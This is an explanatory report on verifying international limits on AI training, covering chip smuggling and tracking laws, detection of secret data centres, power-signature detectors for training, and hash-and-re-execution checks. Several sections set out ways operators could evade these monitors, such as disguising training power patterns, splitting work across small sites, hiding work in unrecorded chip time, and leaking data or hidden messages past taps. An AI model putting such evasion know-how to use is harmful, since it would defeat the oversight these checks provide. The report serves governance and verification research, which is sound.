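US export controls, which restrict the chips companies may sell to China, are the closest thing so far to a real test of tracking AI chips. Some restricted chips have got through. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that the company had complied with the controls. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, his defence was that Nvidia had not known, and a senator demanded the government letters that would show what the company had been told. If Huang is right, a manufacturer can follow the rules and still lose track of its products after the first sale.

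Estimates of total chip smuggling are harder to find than individual cases. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the smuggling as large-scale. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. If the whole sum went on chips at $40,000 each, including a share of the server, it would buy 62,500 chips, enough to do 10²⁶ operations in about 46 days if one operator could use them together. The charges are allegations, and the $40,000 price is invented for illustration.

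Some Dell and Supermicro servers have contained physical trackers, but resellers in Asia reportedly remove them before shipping the machines on, according to Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. A check built into the chip would be harder to remove.

It is hard to say whether more chips would be smuggled under an international agreement than under export controls. A state breaking the agreement could order its customs officers to help, and could spend far more than a criminal network. But an agreement could also give inspectors the right to visit Chinese data centres, a right that American export officials do not have. Smugglers would then have to hide servers from inspectors as well as get them across the border.

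### Tracking products and US law in late 2026

Nvidia first offered its location software to customers as an option. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described a program that let owners of many chips monitor the chips' performance and could also estimate their location from signal delay. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced the product as Fleet Intelligence but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

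On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the rule covers more than 100,000 chips. The rule shows that a manufacturer can introduce location checks on a commercial scale, but it doesn't apply to Nvidia's other customers or to other manufacturers' chips.

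The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill introduced in May 2025, would legally require exporters to use some form of tracking. Its sponsors hoped to offer the industry something in return, and the bill includes a finding that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's own staff had told him in private that they could do it. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

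The bill grew weaker as it moved through Congress. The original would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law, but an August 2025 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 kept the one-year limit and let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signal-delay checks and periodic audits at the customer's site (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text does not require the audits to be random or at short notice, so a customer could move chips before the auditors arrived. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law.

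In July 2026, congressional leaders moved to put the bill and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill. China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new duties for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days.

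The March version of the Chip Security Act would also allow the Commerce Department to keep a register of the location and user of every advanced chip exported from the United States. Rehman wants Congress to make the register compulsory, because a future treaty could use it. However, the register would leave out the chips in American data centres and those that China makes for itself. The United States alone would control it, so China would probably not accept it as evidence of American restraint.

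A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese developer could rent computing time on registered chips in Malaysia, and the chips would all pass the check. The defence bill partly addresses this by requiring a licence for remote access to AI chips. An international register would also need to record the customers of large data centres.

### Watching from outside

No register would be complete, so a verifier would also look for undeclared data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods, grouped by the cooperation they require.

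| What the method requires | Methods |
|---|---|
| No permission from the suspected state | Satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Access granted by the suspected state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Rules on how companies build chips | Location tracking, automatic reports of forbidden use |

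Satellites are the most familiar tool for finding hidden data centres. Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, enough to see cooling equipment and deliveries, and infrared sensors can detect the heat that chips give off. Nuclear inspectors already use satellite images to check what states tell them and to plan visits. But a data centre may look like any other large building, and its owner can put it underground or send the heat elsewhere. A site with 10,000 chips produces about 14 megawatts of heat. If it released all its heat into a river carrying ten cubic metres of water a second, the water would warm by only a third of a degree. A site with 100,000 chips would warm the same river by more than three degrees, which would be much harder to overlook. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

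Electricity records could also miss a hidden data centre. If a verifier knows how much power reaches a building, it can estimate how many chips the building could run. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining the data by espionage or by measuring activity on the grid, though they expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. The 14-megawatt site would use only about 1/8,000 of the electricity in a country that consumes 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. The operator could also build it inside a power station, so that it drew nothing from the public grid. Power data is more useful for checking a site the verifier already suspects.

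Customs and financial records can expose a project before it starts. A sudden rise in chip imports that no declared data centre can explain would be suspicious, as would large payments to server makers from a company with no apparent business. The United States already tracks defence exports through its Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check buyers before a licence is granted, before the goods are shipped and after they arrive. But customs and financial records depend on people filling them in honestly. Smugglers can describe a server as something else, and shell companies can divide one large purchase into many small ones. Ten thousand chips at $40,000 each would cost $400 million, which a large state could hide in a military budget. Import records would also miss any chips the state makes itself.

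Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit agents. They can start without anyone's permission, and they may discover both that a building exists and what it is for. But their findings are hard to use in an international dispute, because an agency that knows about a secret data centre from an agent inside it may refuse to show its evidence. Other governments then have to decide whether to believe it.

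### Insiders

A secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them might tell the verifier. Suppose each person involved has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. It is also 18 percent if the government chooses 200 very loyal people, each with a 0.1 percent chance of reporting. This is why Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear, although it needs no new technology and could begin soon. Staff can also report only a violation that they recognise, and an electrician may not know whether the building is on the register.

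Money can encourage people to report violations. Wasil and colleagues cite a US financial regulator that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties resulting from their information. After the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customers' funds, three people who exposed it received $83 million. Those three reported a company to their own government, whereas an employee of a secret state project would be reporting the government to foreigners and might face a charge of treason. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous channels, legal support and protection across borders, but they accept that a determined state could block its employees from making contact.

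If inspectors regularly interview many employees in private at every declared site, a whistleblower does not have to take the first step or attract attention by asking for a meeting. Interviewers can also compare accounts. One engineer might say that a hall has been empty since March, while another says that he repaired servers there in May. Baker and colleagues expect inconsistencies like this to expose some violations. They also mention better lie detection as a possible aid, since accomplices may lie well, but warn that governments could abuse it. Interviews would tend to miss a completely secret site, unless inspectors could question people who might have moved there from declared ones.

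### How long could a secret project last?

Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as unclear, so any estimate of how long a project could stay hidden depends on assumed chances of detection. The table applies three invented monthly chances to the 10,000-chip site, which needs about nine and a half months for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A project in an existing building has to stay hidden only during the run, while one that needs a new building must also stay hidden during 18 months of construction. The table assumes the same monthly risk of discovery during construction and the run.

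| Chance of discovery each month | Run finishes in secret, existing building | Run finishes in secret, new building |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 57% |
| 5% | 61% | 24% |
| 10% | 37% | 6% |

The construction period greatly affects the chance of detection, so the verifier has reason to survey existing industrial buildings before an agreement begins. Adding methods also helps. Five independent methods, each with a 5 percent chance of finding the project in a given month, would together have a 23 percent chance. Real methods would add less than this because they are not independent. A small site in a cavern beside a power station might not show up in either satellite images or grid data, and a loyal workforce might reveal nothing through either whistleblowing or interviews.

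A cheat could use more chips to shorten the time at risk of detection, but the project would then draw more power, leave a much larger gap in the chip register and probably need more staff. A verifier that suspects a project exists still has to locate the site and persuade other governments before the run ends.

### The limits of counting chips

The register would have to begin with millions of chips that companies had already sold. Manufacturers know who first bought them, but many owners have since moved or resold them. If a country had a million old chips and the first count missed 5 percent, 50,000 could stay outside the system, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. Governments could offer an amnesty to owners who declared forgotten chips, then compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor to existing chips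 to report their location, but this would help only with chips the verifier had already found. The problem should shrink as old chips wear out, though this could take years.

Domestic chip production is a more lasting difficulty. Scher and Thiergart count the concentration of the chip industry as an advantage, and note that export controls increase it by keeping AI computing in fewer countries. Those controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which an American register would not cover. An agreement would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories, and China would presumably demand the same in factories that supply the United States. Chip factories are large and full of specialised equipment, so they should be harder to hide than data centres, but an undeclared production line inside a known factory might be the greater danger.

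Small sites could escape detection by both satellites and electricity records. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would have the same capacity as the 10,000-chip data centre, but each would draw only 0.7 megawatts. They would lose some efficiency by working together over long distances and would have to exchange a lot of data. MIRI points out that monitoring large data centres encourages cheats to develop this kind of distributed training. The chip register is the best defence, because 10,000 chips missing from it are just as easy to notice whether they are in one building or twenty.

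That defence weakens as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, then after two years the 10,000 missing chips could produce in 32 days a model that once took them 289. To ensure that training such a model on missing chips still took a full year, a verifier would have to lower its tolerance from 7,900 missing chips to fewer than 900. Tighter accounting could help for a while, but clerical errors and broken chips would not decline at the same rate. MIRI expects that states will eventually have to widen the definition of AI hardware too. Most ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards are still too weak to need monitoring, and a register that included them would have to cover machines in offices and homes.

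## Can power use and network traffic reveal AI training?

A register can show that 100,000 chips are where they should be, but not whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues suggest that coarse measurements such as power draw might distinguish these uses. A verifier could take them with its own instruments, without reading anyone's code or data. Researchers tested the idea in 2026 on small numbers of chips and in simulation.

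### Why training has a beat

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then pool their results, update the weights and begin another round, which none of them can start until the slowest has finished. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that chips use much more power when calculating than when communicating, so the whole site's power demand rises and falls with every round.

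*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a design for smoothing these swings, estimates that an H100 chip's power draw falls by 80 percent, while Ko and Zhu (2025) model a fall of about 30 percent in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Even at 30 percent, 10,000 chips drawing 700 watts each would produce a swing of 2.1 megawatts roughly once a second.

Power use during inference fluctuates, but usually without a steady rhythm. Requests arrive at different times and vary in length, and the serving software keeps adding new ones and removing finished ones.

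Dominion Energy, a US utility, has recorded the training beat at a real site. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) examines power swings that engineers noticed at a data centre's substation after a local line outage. Longer records showed that the swings came from the data centre's own working cycle, although they looked like a grid fault. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives their frequency as about 0.40 hertz, or one beat every two and a half seconds. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) reports that the load draws 100 megawatts and that its pattern can change completely every few days as the operator changes the workload. These studies show that the beat can reach the grid, but they did not test whether a verifier could identify training at a site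 whose workload it did not know.

### Traffic between chips

Training also requires far more communication between chips than inference does. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each round of training produces two bytes of results per weight. Sending those two terabytes over a link of 25 gigabits a second would take almost 11 minutes. If the calculation in each round took one second, the chips would be idle over 99 percent of the time. The same link could carry hundreds of thousands of text answers to users every second.

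An agreement could therefore divide a data centre into small groups of chips with slow links between them. Each group could serve customers, but the groups could not easily train one large model together. MIRI's draft treaty uses similar limits to define groups small enough to go unregistered. According to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, these limits include 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory and network connections of 25 gigabits a second.

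Parshall thinks the bandwidth limit alone would do little to stop a determined evader. In newer forms of distributed training, each group trains its own copy of the model and exchanges results only occasionally. If the groups in the example exchanged results every three hours, they would lose only about 6 percent of their time to the slow link. The memory limit is a stronger obstacle, because each group must hold a whole copy of the model. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, while inference can need as little as one. A group with 1,280 gigabytes could therefore run a model of about a trillion weights but train one of only about 80 billion.

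A verifier could also monitor network traffic, but not from outside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the traffic distinctive of training stays on the internal network. The data that enters and leaves a training site is small in volume and irregular. Inspectors would need equipment on the internal cables or trustworthy readings from the chips.

### A detector for a whole data centre

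Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that needs only one meter on a data centre's power supply. They had no recordings from a working data centre, so they tested it only on simulated power traces.

Their training model follows Ko and Zhu's, with power alternating between high and low phases 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. They added a slow drift in the timing, because real runs slow down when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. They devised the inference model themselves. It combines a constant load with random fluctuations and short bursts for processing users' prompts. Each simulated site uses 90 percent of its peak power for one main workload, either a large training run or inference. The rest goes to eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The meter records only the site's total power, 20 times a second,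 with a small random error.

The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then searches for a line, meaning a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame and moves only slowly. The score of the best line is

V = (1/36) × [sum of *L* − number of frequency steps moved]

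where *L* is the natural logarithm of the line's strength in a frame divided by the median strength in that frame. A line that stood 2.7 times above the median in every frame and never moved would score 1. Each step to a neighbouring frequency lowers the score by 1/36, so the detector can follow a drifting beat but gains little by jumping between random peaks. An alarm requires a score of about 0.91. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73.

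The detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training when its threshold was set so that 1 percent of five-minute periods of honest activity would raise a false alarm. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the frequency was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

One false alarm per hundred periods would still mean almost three a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the scores over a day and set a much stricter threshold, intended to give a false alarm on one honest day in 1,000. It gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days.

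The meter would need to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Ordinary smart meters would be far too slow, since they typically report every 15 minutes or every hour. A suitable meter could still be a simple device.

### The cost of hiding

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways for an operator to disguise training, at 46 settings in all. In 43 of those settings, the detector caught at least 95 percent of five-minute training periods. The most effective disguise hid 73 percent of the periods, but the day-long test caught 87 percent of the runs that used it. Almost all the remaining 13 percent would have gone undetected however long the test ran.

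In a small experiment on a real chip, training a model to the same performance with that disguise took 93 percent more compute. Another version of the disguise took 267 percent more, and the detector caught every run that used it within six hours. If the 93 percent figure held for large models, the 289-day run on 10,000 chips from the first section would take about 558 days. But the experiment used a model with only 30 million weights, and nobody knows how much extra compute a frontier model would need. An operator might also find a disguise that requires less extra compute.

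### What the simulation leaves out

Dominion's beat of 0.40 hertz is within the detector's search range but below the range in which the simulation placed large training runs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites production measurements in which power swings repeated as slowly as once every tens of seconds. The detector would miss the main beat of such a run unless the verifier searched lower frequencies, which would require longer frames.

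Honest operators may also remove the signal to protect the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility Southern Company limits power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. A site with 100,000 chips whose demand swings by 21 megawatts would probably have to smooth it. Nvidia has built power smoothing into newer chips, and the *EasyRider* equipment spreads a sudden drop in demand over tens of seconds. The verifier might then need a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, or access inside the racks if the smoothing happens there.

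Tests at working sites would settle some of these questions. *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls such tests a natural next step and proposes that Australia support voluntary pilots in its data centres. Kimpson and colleagues plan to study many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

### Measurements on real chips

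The Lowy article's optimism is based on *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights, because its power draw briefly dips at that point.

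In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training using the power, temperature and activity counters built into Nvidia chips. They tested nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together. Training on several chips was harder to hide than training on one, partly because of the traffic between them. But the operator controls the software that reads the counters and could falsify the results, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware.

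Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a GPU was doing its declared work rather than whether it was training. He recorded an H200's supply current during permitted inference and while idle, then had the detector flag anything that differed from those recordings.

| Study | Measurement | Result for undisguised training | Hardest disguise that the detector had not seen before |
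|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own counters | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in power cable | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current in power cable | 100% detected | At least 99.9% detected |

Kimpson's last result looks the best, but he did not test the disguise that caused the most trouble in the other two studies. His monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, and the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine their readings. The inspectors would need to record every permitted workload. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all of it. If an operator secretly trained a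 model during the recordings, the detector could learn to accept training, so the inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely.

### Small sites on the national grid

Parshall applies power monitoring to undeclared sites, including some much smaller than the 500-chip sites in the previous section. Sixteen H100 chips and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power at night. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had demand nearly as steady as a training site's. Utilities already look for similar irregularities in power use. BC Hydro in Canada compared the power entering its local lines with the power recorded by customers' meters, and reduced cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that the growers' sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts each.

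This makes small sites easier to find than would be expected from their size, at least where the utility cooperates. Chips behind a factory's meter would be much harder to spot. Parshall estimates that finding them could require around 30,000 inspections a year in the United States, similar to the current number of workplace safety inspections. The method is better suited to governments policing private companies than to rival states policing each other, because a state could withhold its grid data or generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce over 100 megawatts.

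### Workloads that blur the distinction

Kimpson and colleagues tested classifiers on five simulated loads that did not train a model. The loads included a non-AI program with a cycle similar to that of training, an oscillating power controller and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. The classifiers labelled at least 97 percent of the traces from each load as training. Large batches of inference, such as an overnight evaluation of a model, might cause the same error at a real site.

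If an agreement allows small training runs, the detector may find a beat without showing which run produced it or whether that run is above the limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that total electricity use is a poor guide to a run's size, because the energy a chip needs for each operation varies with the kind of arithmetic and the data. On A100 chips, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's normal capacity. Re-running the declared work could reduce this to 5.9 percent under the most favourable assumptions. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would leave room for hidden work equivalent to 5,900 chips, fewer than the 7,900 needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year.

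Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it consists largely of inference. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. A developer can generate the attempts on one set of chips and update the weights on another. The first set would resemble ordinary inference, and only the second would produce a training beat. If the same chips alternated between the two jobs, each cycle could last minutes, which is far too long for the detector's current range. None of these detection studies reports a test of reinforcement learning, and this gap is serious because developers now rely on it more. The nearest evidence is a simulated run whose timing drifted and slipped, which three classifiers caught in 47 to 100 percent of traces. Network traffic may be a better clue, since chips that generate attempts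 need frequent copies of the updated weights, while an ordinary service can use the same weights for weeks.

### What an alarm can justify

Suppose a verifier monitors 100 sites for a day, and one of them is running forbidden training with the most effective disguise. If the verifier has an 87 percent chance of detecting the training and a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm at each honest site, about 90 percent of alarms would be genuine. If five of the honest sites ran batch jobs with a regular cycle, nearly all five would raise alarms too, and the share of genuine alarms would fall to about 15 percent. A verifier could keep a list of known harmless patterns at each site, though an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

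An alarm is therefore a good reason to inspect but weak evidence of a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may turn out to have an innocent cause. The agreement could entitle inspectors to see the site's records for the relevant hours and interview its staff. It could also require operators to declare every workload, so that undeclared work would be a violation even if nobody could prove it was training. Inspectors would still have to confirm that undeclared work took place, because a faulty reference recording can trigger the same alarm.

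The absence of alarms is weak evidence of compliance, because the monitor may be failing to detect hidden training. In one of Kimpson's tests, a badly calibrated monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would need to run known training jobs from time to time, including some that closely resemble the permitted work, to check that the monitor still detects them.

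## How can declared work be checked without exposing secrets?

To follow up a suspicious power reading, an inspector needs to know what the chips were doing. The operator's files would show this, but they also contain model weights, training methods, customers' messages and perhaps military work, which no government would hand to a rival. Most recent proposals address this problem in a similar way. The operator commits to a digital fingerprint of each piece of work as it happens. The verifier later picks some of the work at random, a sealed computer on site runs it again, and the verifier receives only the result of the check.

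### Fingerprints of hidden files

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. A common type has 256 binary digits. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find a second file with the same hash. An operator that gives the verifier a hash has therefore committed itself to the file without showing it. If the operator later produces an altered file, the hashes won't match.

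A hash does little to hide a record if the verifier can guess what the record contains. If a record could contain only the word "training" or the word "inference", the verifier could hash both and see which one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. A hash also doesn't show that a record is true, since an operator can hash a false one. The verifier therefore has to run some of the work again, which researchers call re-execution.

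### Shavit's training records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies this idea to large training runs. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, containing the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each snapshot to a transcript. The two sides would then repeat parts of the training to confirm that the recorded run produced the snapshot.

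As in the earlier search for dummy servers, randomly sampling about 200 of a country's 650,000 chips would usually be enough to catch a secret run on 10,000 of them. A transcript would also let inspectors check more than the amount of compute. For example, they could check whether the training data included code for cyberattacks. But Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design with open problems, and it relies on security features that many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked.

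### A sealed room in the operator's building

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes recording the traffic around the chips instead, so that nobody has to trust the chips. It assumes two rival states, each with the world's best hackers and the full cooperation of its own companies. The chips would work in groups of a few hundred, each with a monitored connection to the outside. A single user's request would be handled as follows.

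1. The request enters through an optical cable and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies traffic, hashes everything that passes in fixed batches. It is too simple to interpret the content.
2. The hashes go to both the verifier and the operator. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists what each group of hashes represents.
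4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed room in the operator's building.
5. The operator supplies the matching data, the model and the details needed to repeat the work. At least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, compare the data with the hashes and run the work again.
6. The computers screen the work for forbidden uses, possibly with the help of AI agents, and compare their conclusions.
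7. If the conclusions agree, a short verdict leaves the room and both sides see it.

An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the operator may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. If the three computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and the two sides also investigate.

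The room needs several computers because no accepted method can prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya notes that they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In this design, the shared parts are mostly optical. A splitter, for example, can be two strands of glass fused together so that both sides receive the same light. An inspector can examine it under a microscope. The fast chips that repeat the work don't need to be trustworthy. A small, secure computer gives them the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so they cannot pass the check by copying it.

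Very little information leaves the room. If the verifier makes 300 checks a day and each yields a pass or a fail, the verdicts carry at most 300 bits a day. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it through the verdicts would take about 73 million years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into one day's verdicts. Cankaya therefore wants the operator to remove hidden signals from message timing, and wants a limit on technical faults, because a malicious computer could send a signal through deliberate faults.

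The operator also has to store its customers' data until the verifier has chosen its sample, but some AI companies offer customers a promise to keep none of it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could choose from the hashes soon after receiving them, so the operator could delete everything else within days. This would weaken one advantage of Cankaya's design, that the verifier could re-examine old records with better software.

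Training is harder to monitor this way than inference. The chips in a large run exchange data constantly, so the monitored group might have to include the whole cluster. Otherwise the taps would have to go on the internal network, which carries far more traffic.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a fraction *f* of the recorded segments of work is false and the verifier re-runs *n* segments at random. Each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

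1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of segments are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

| False segments | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as informative for a billion segments as for a million. This means a cap on training compute can be verified with few checks. In the earlier example, a cheat needed the time of about 7,900 chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is 7.9 percent of the chip time. If every segment covers the same amount of chip time, 37 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching a false account of the run. Sampling is much weaker against rare misuse. If one request in a million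 helped somebody design a pathogen, 300 checks would have a 0.03 percent chance of finding one.

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample, so the verifier must choose the sample only after receiving the hashes. It also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks catch a 1 percent violation with 78 percent probability, and the verifier needs about 600 to reach 95 percent. The formula also counts all segments equally, whatever their size, so an operator could put a month of forbidden work into one segment. To prevent this, the rules must fix the segment size or the verifier must sample in proportion to chip time.

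### Work that nobody recorded

As in the first section's example, an operator could record 90 percent of its chip time accurately and hide a project in the other 10 percent. All 300 checks would pass, and so would three million, because the formula applies only to work on the list.

Taps make this harder, since they hash whatever crosses the boundary, declared or not. But a secret training run could send very little across it, and an operator might smuggle data past the tap by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya proposes shielding and jamming to hold such leaks below about a kilobit a second, since stopping them completely would be much harder. At that speed, moving the trillion-weight model out would take about 250 years, but a hidden model could still send around 20 words of text a second, enough to go on answering questions for its owner.

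The verifier therefore also has to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time. Power readings can help, although the most favourable estimate in the previous section still left room for hidden work equal to 5.9 percent of capacity. The verifier could also fill all of a machine's memory with random data and request pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that kept a hidden model would not have room for all the data and would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Local memory can respond in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can measure this difference reliably. The test would also stop a group of chips from working for tens of minutes.

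### When honest re-runs disagree

Running the same model twice on the same input can give slightly different numbers. AI chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the split, which affects the order of the additions, can change with the software or with the number of requests in a batch.

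One solution is to set a tolerance. The verifier repeats honest work many times, measures how much the results vary, and accepts differences within that range. It should also run known violations, such as substituting a smaller model, to check that their results fall outside the range. If one honest check in 1,000 fails, 300 checks a day will produce about two false alarms a week. A looser tolerance would reduce false alarms but make cheating easier.

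Re-running shorter segments allows a tighter limit on errors. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that errors grow with the length of the re-run because small differences accumulate. In its inference tests, using more precise 32-bit numbers reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But shorter training segments require the developer to save more checkpoints, and greater precision normally slows the chips.

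Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that if a check tolerates small variations in results, an operator could hide messages in them or use them to disguise extra work on the same chips. The paper's experiments suggest that inference usually needs no tolerance. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip model, software, model weights, division of work among chips and batch size were the same. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as one whole number per step. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let processors add their results in whatever order they finished.

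The verifier may not need the same kind of chips that did the declared work. Cankaya wrote a slow proof-of-concept program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip, mostly for individual parts of an AI model with 4 billion weights. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real one. At that rate, 300 daily checks of one chip-second each would cost about as much as running 35 AI chips all day. The operator of a large data centre could afford that, but checks of an hour each would be far too expensive.

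Exact results also make rounding errors useful as evidence. If an operator secretly adds requests to a batch, the batch size changes and the declared results may no longer match. But Cankaya found that the batch size stopped affecting the results when the chips were processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words), so extra requests could go unnoticed with such prompts.

Developers could avoid the rounding problem by using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order, but they would have to convert their models to whole numbers first. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) confirmed this reproducibility for its own software with 200,000 randomised test cases. The best precedent for training is Google DeepMind, which, according to Baker and colleagues, trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic equipment.

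### Fake records that pass the test

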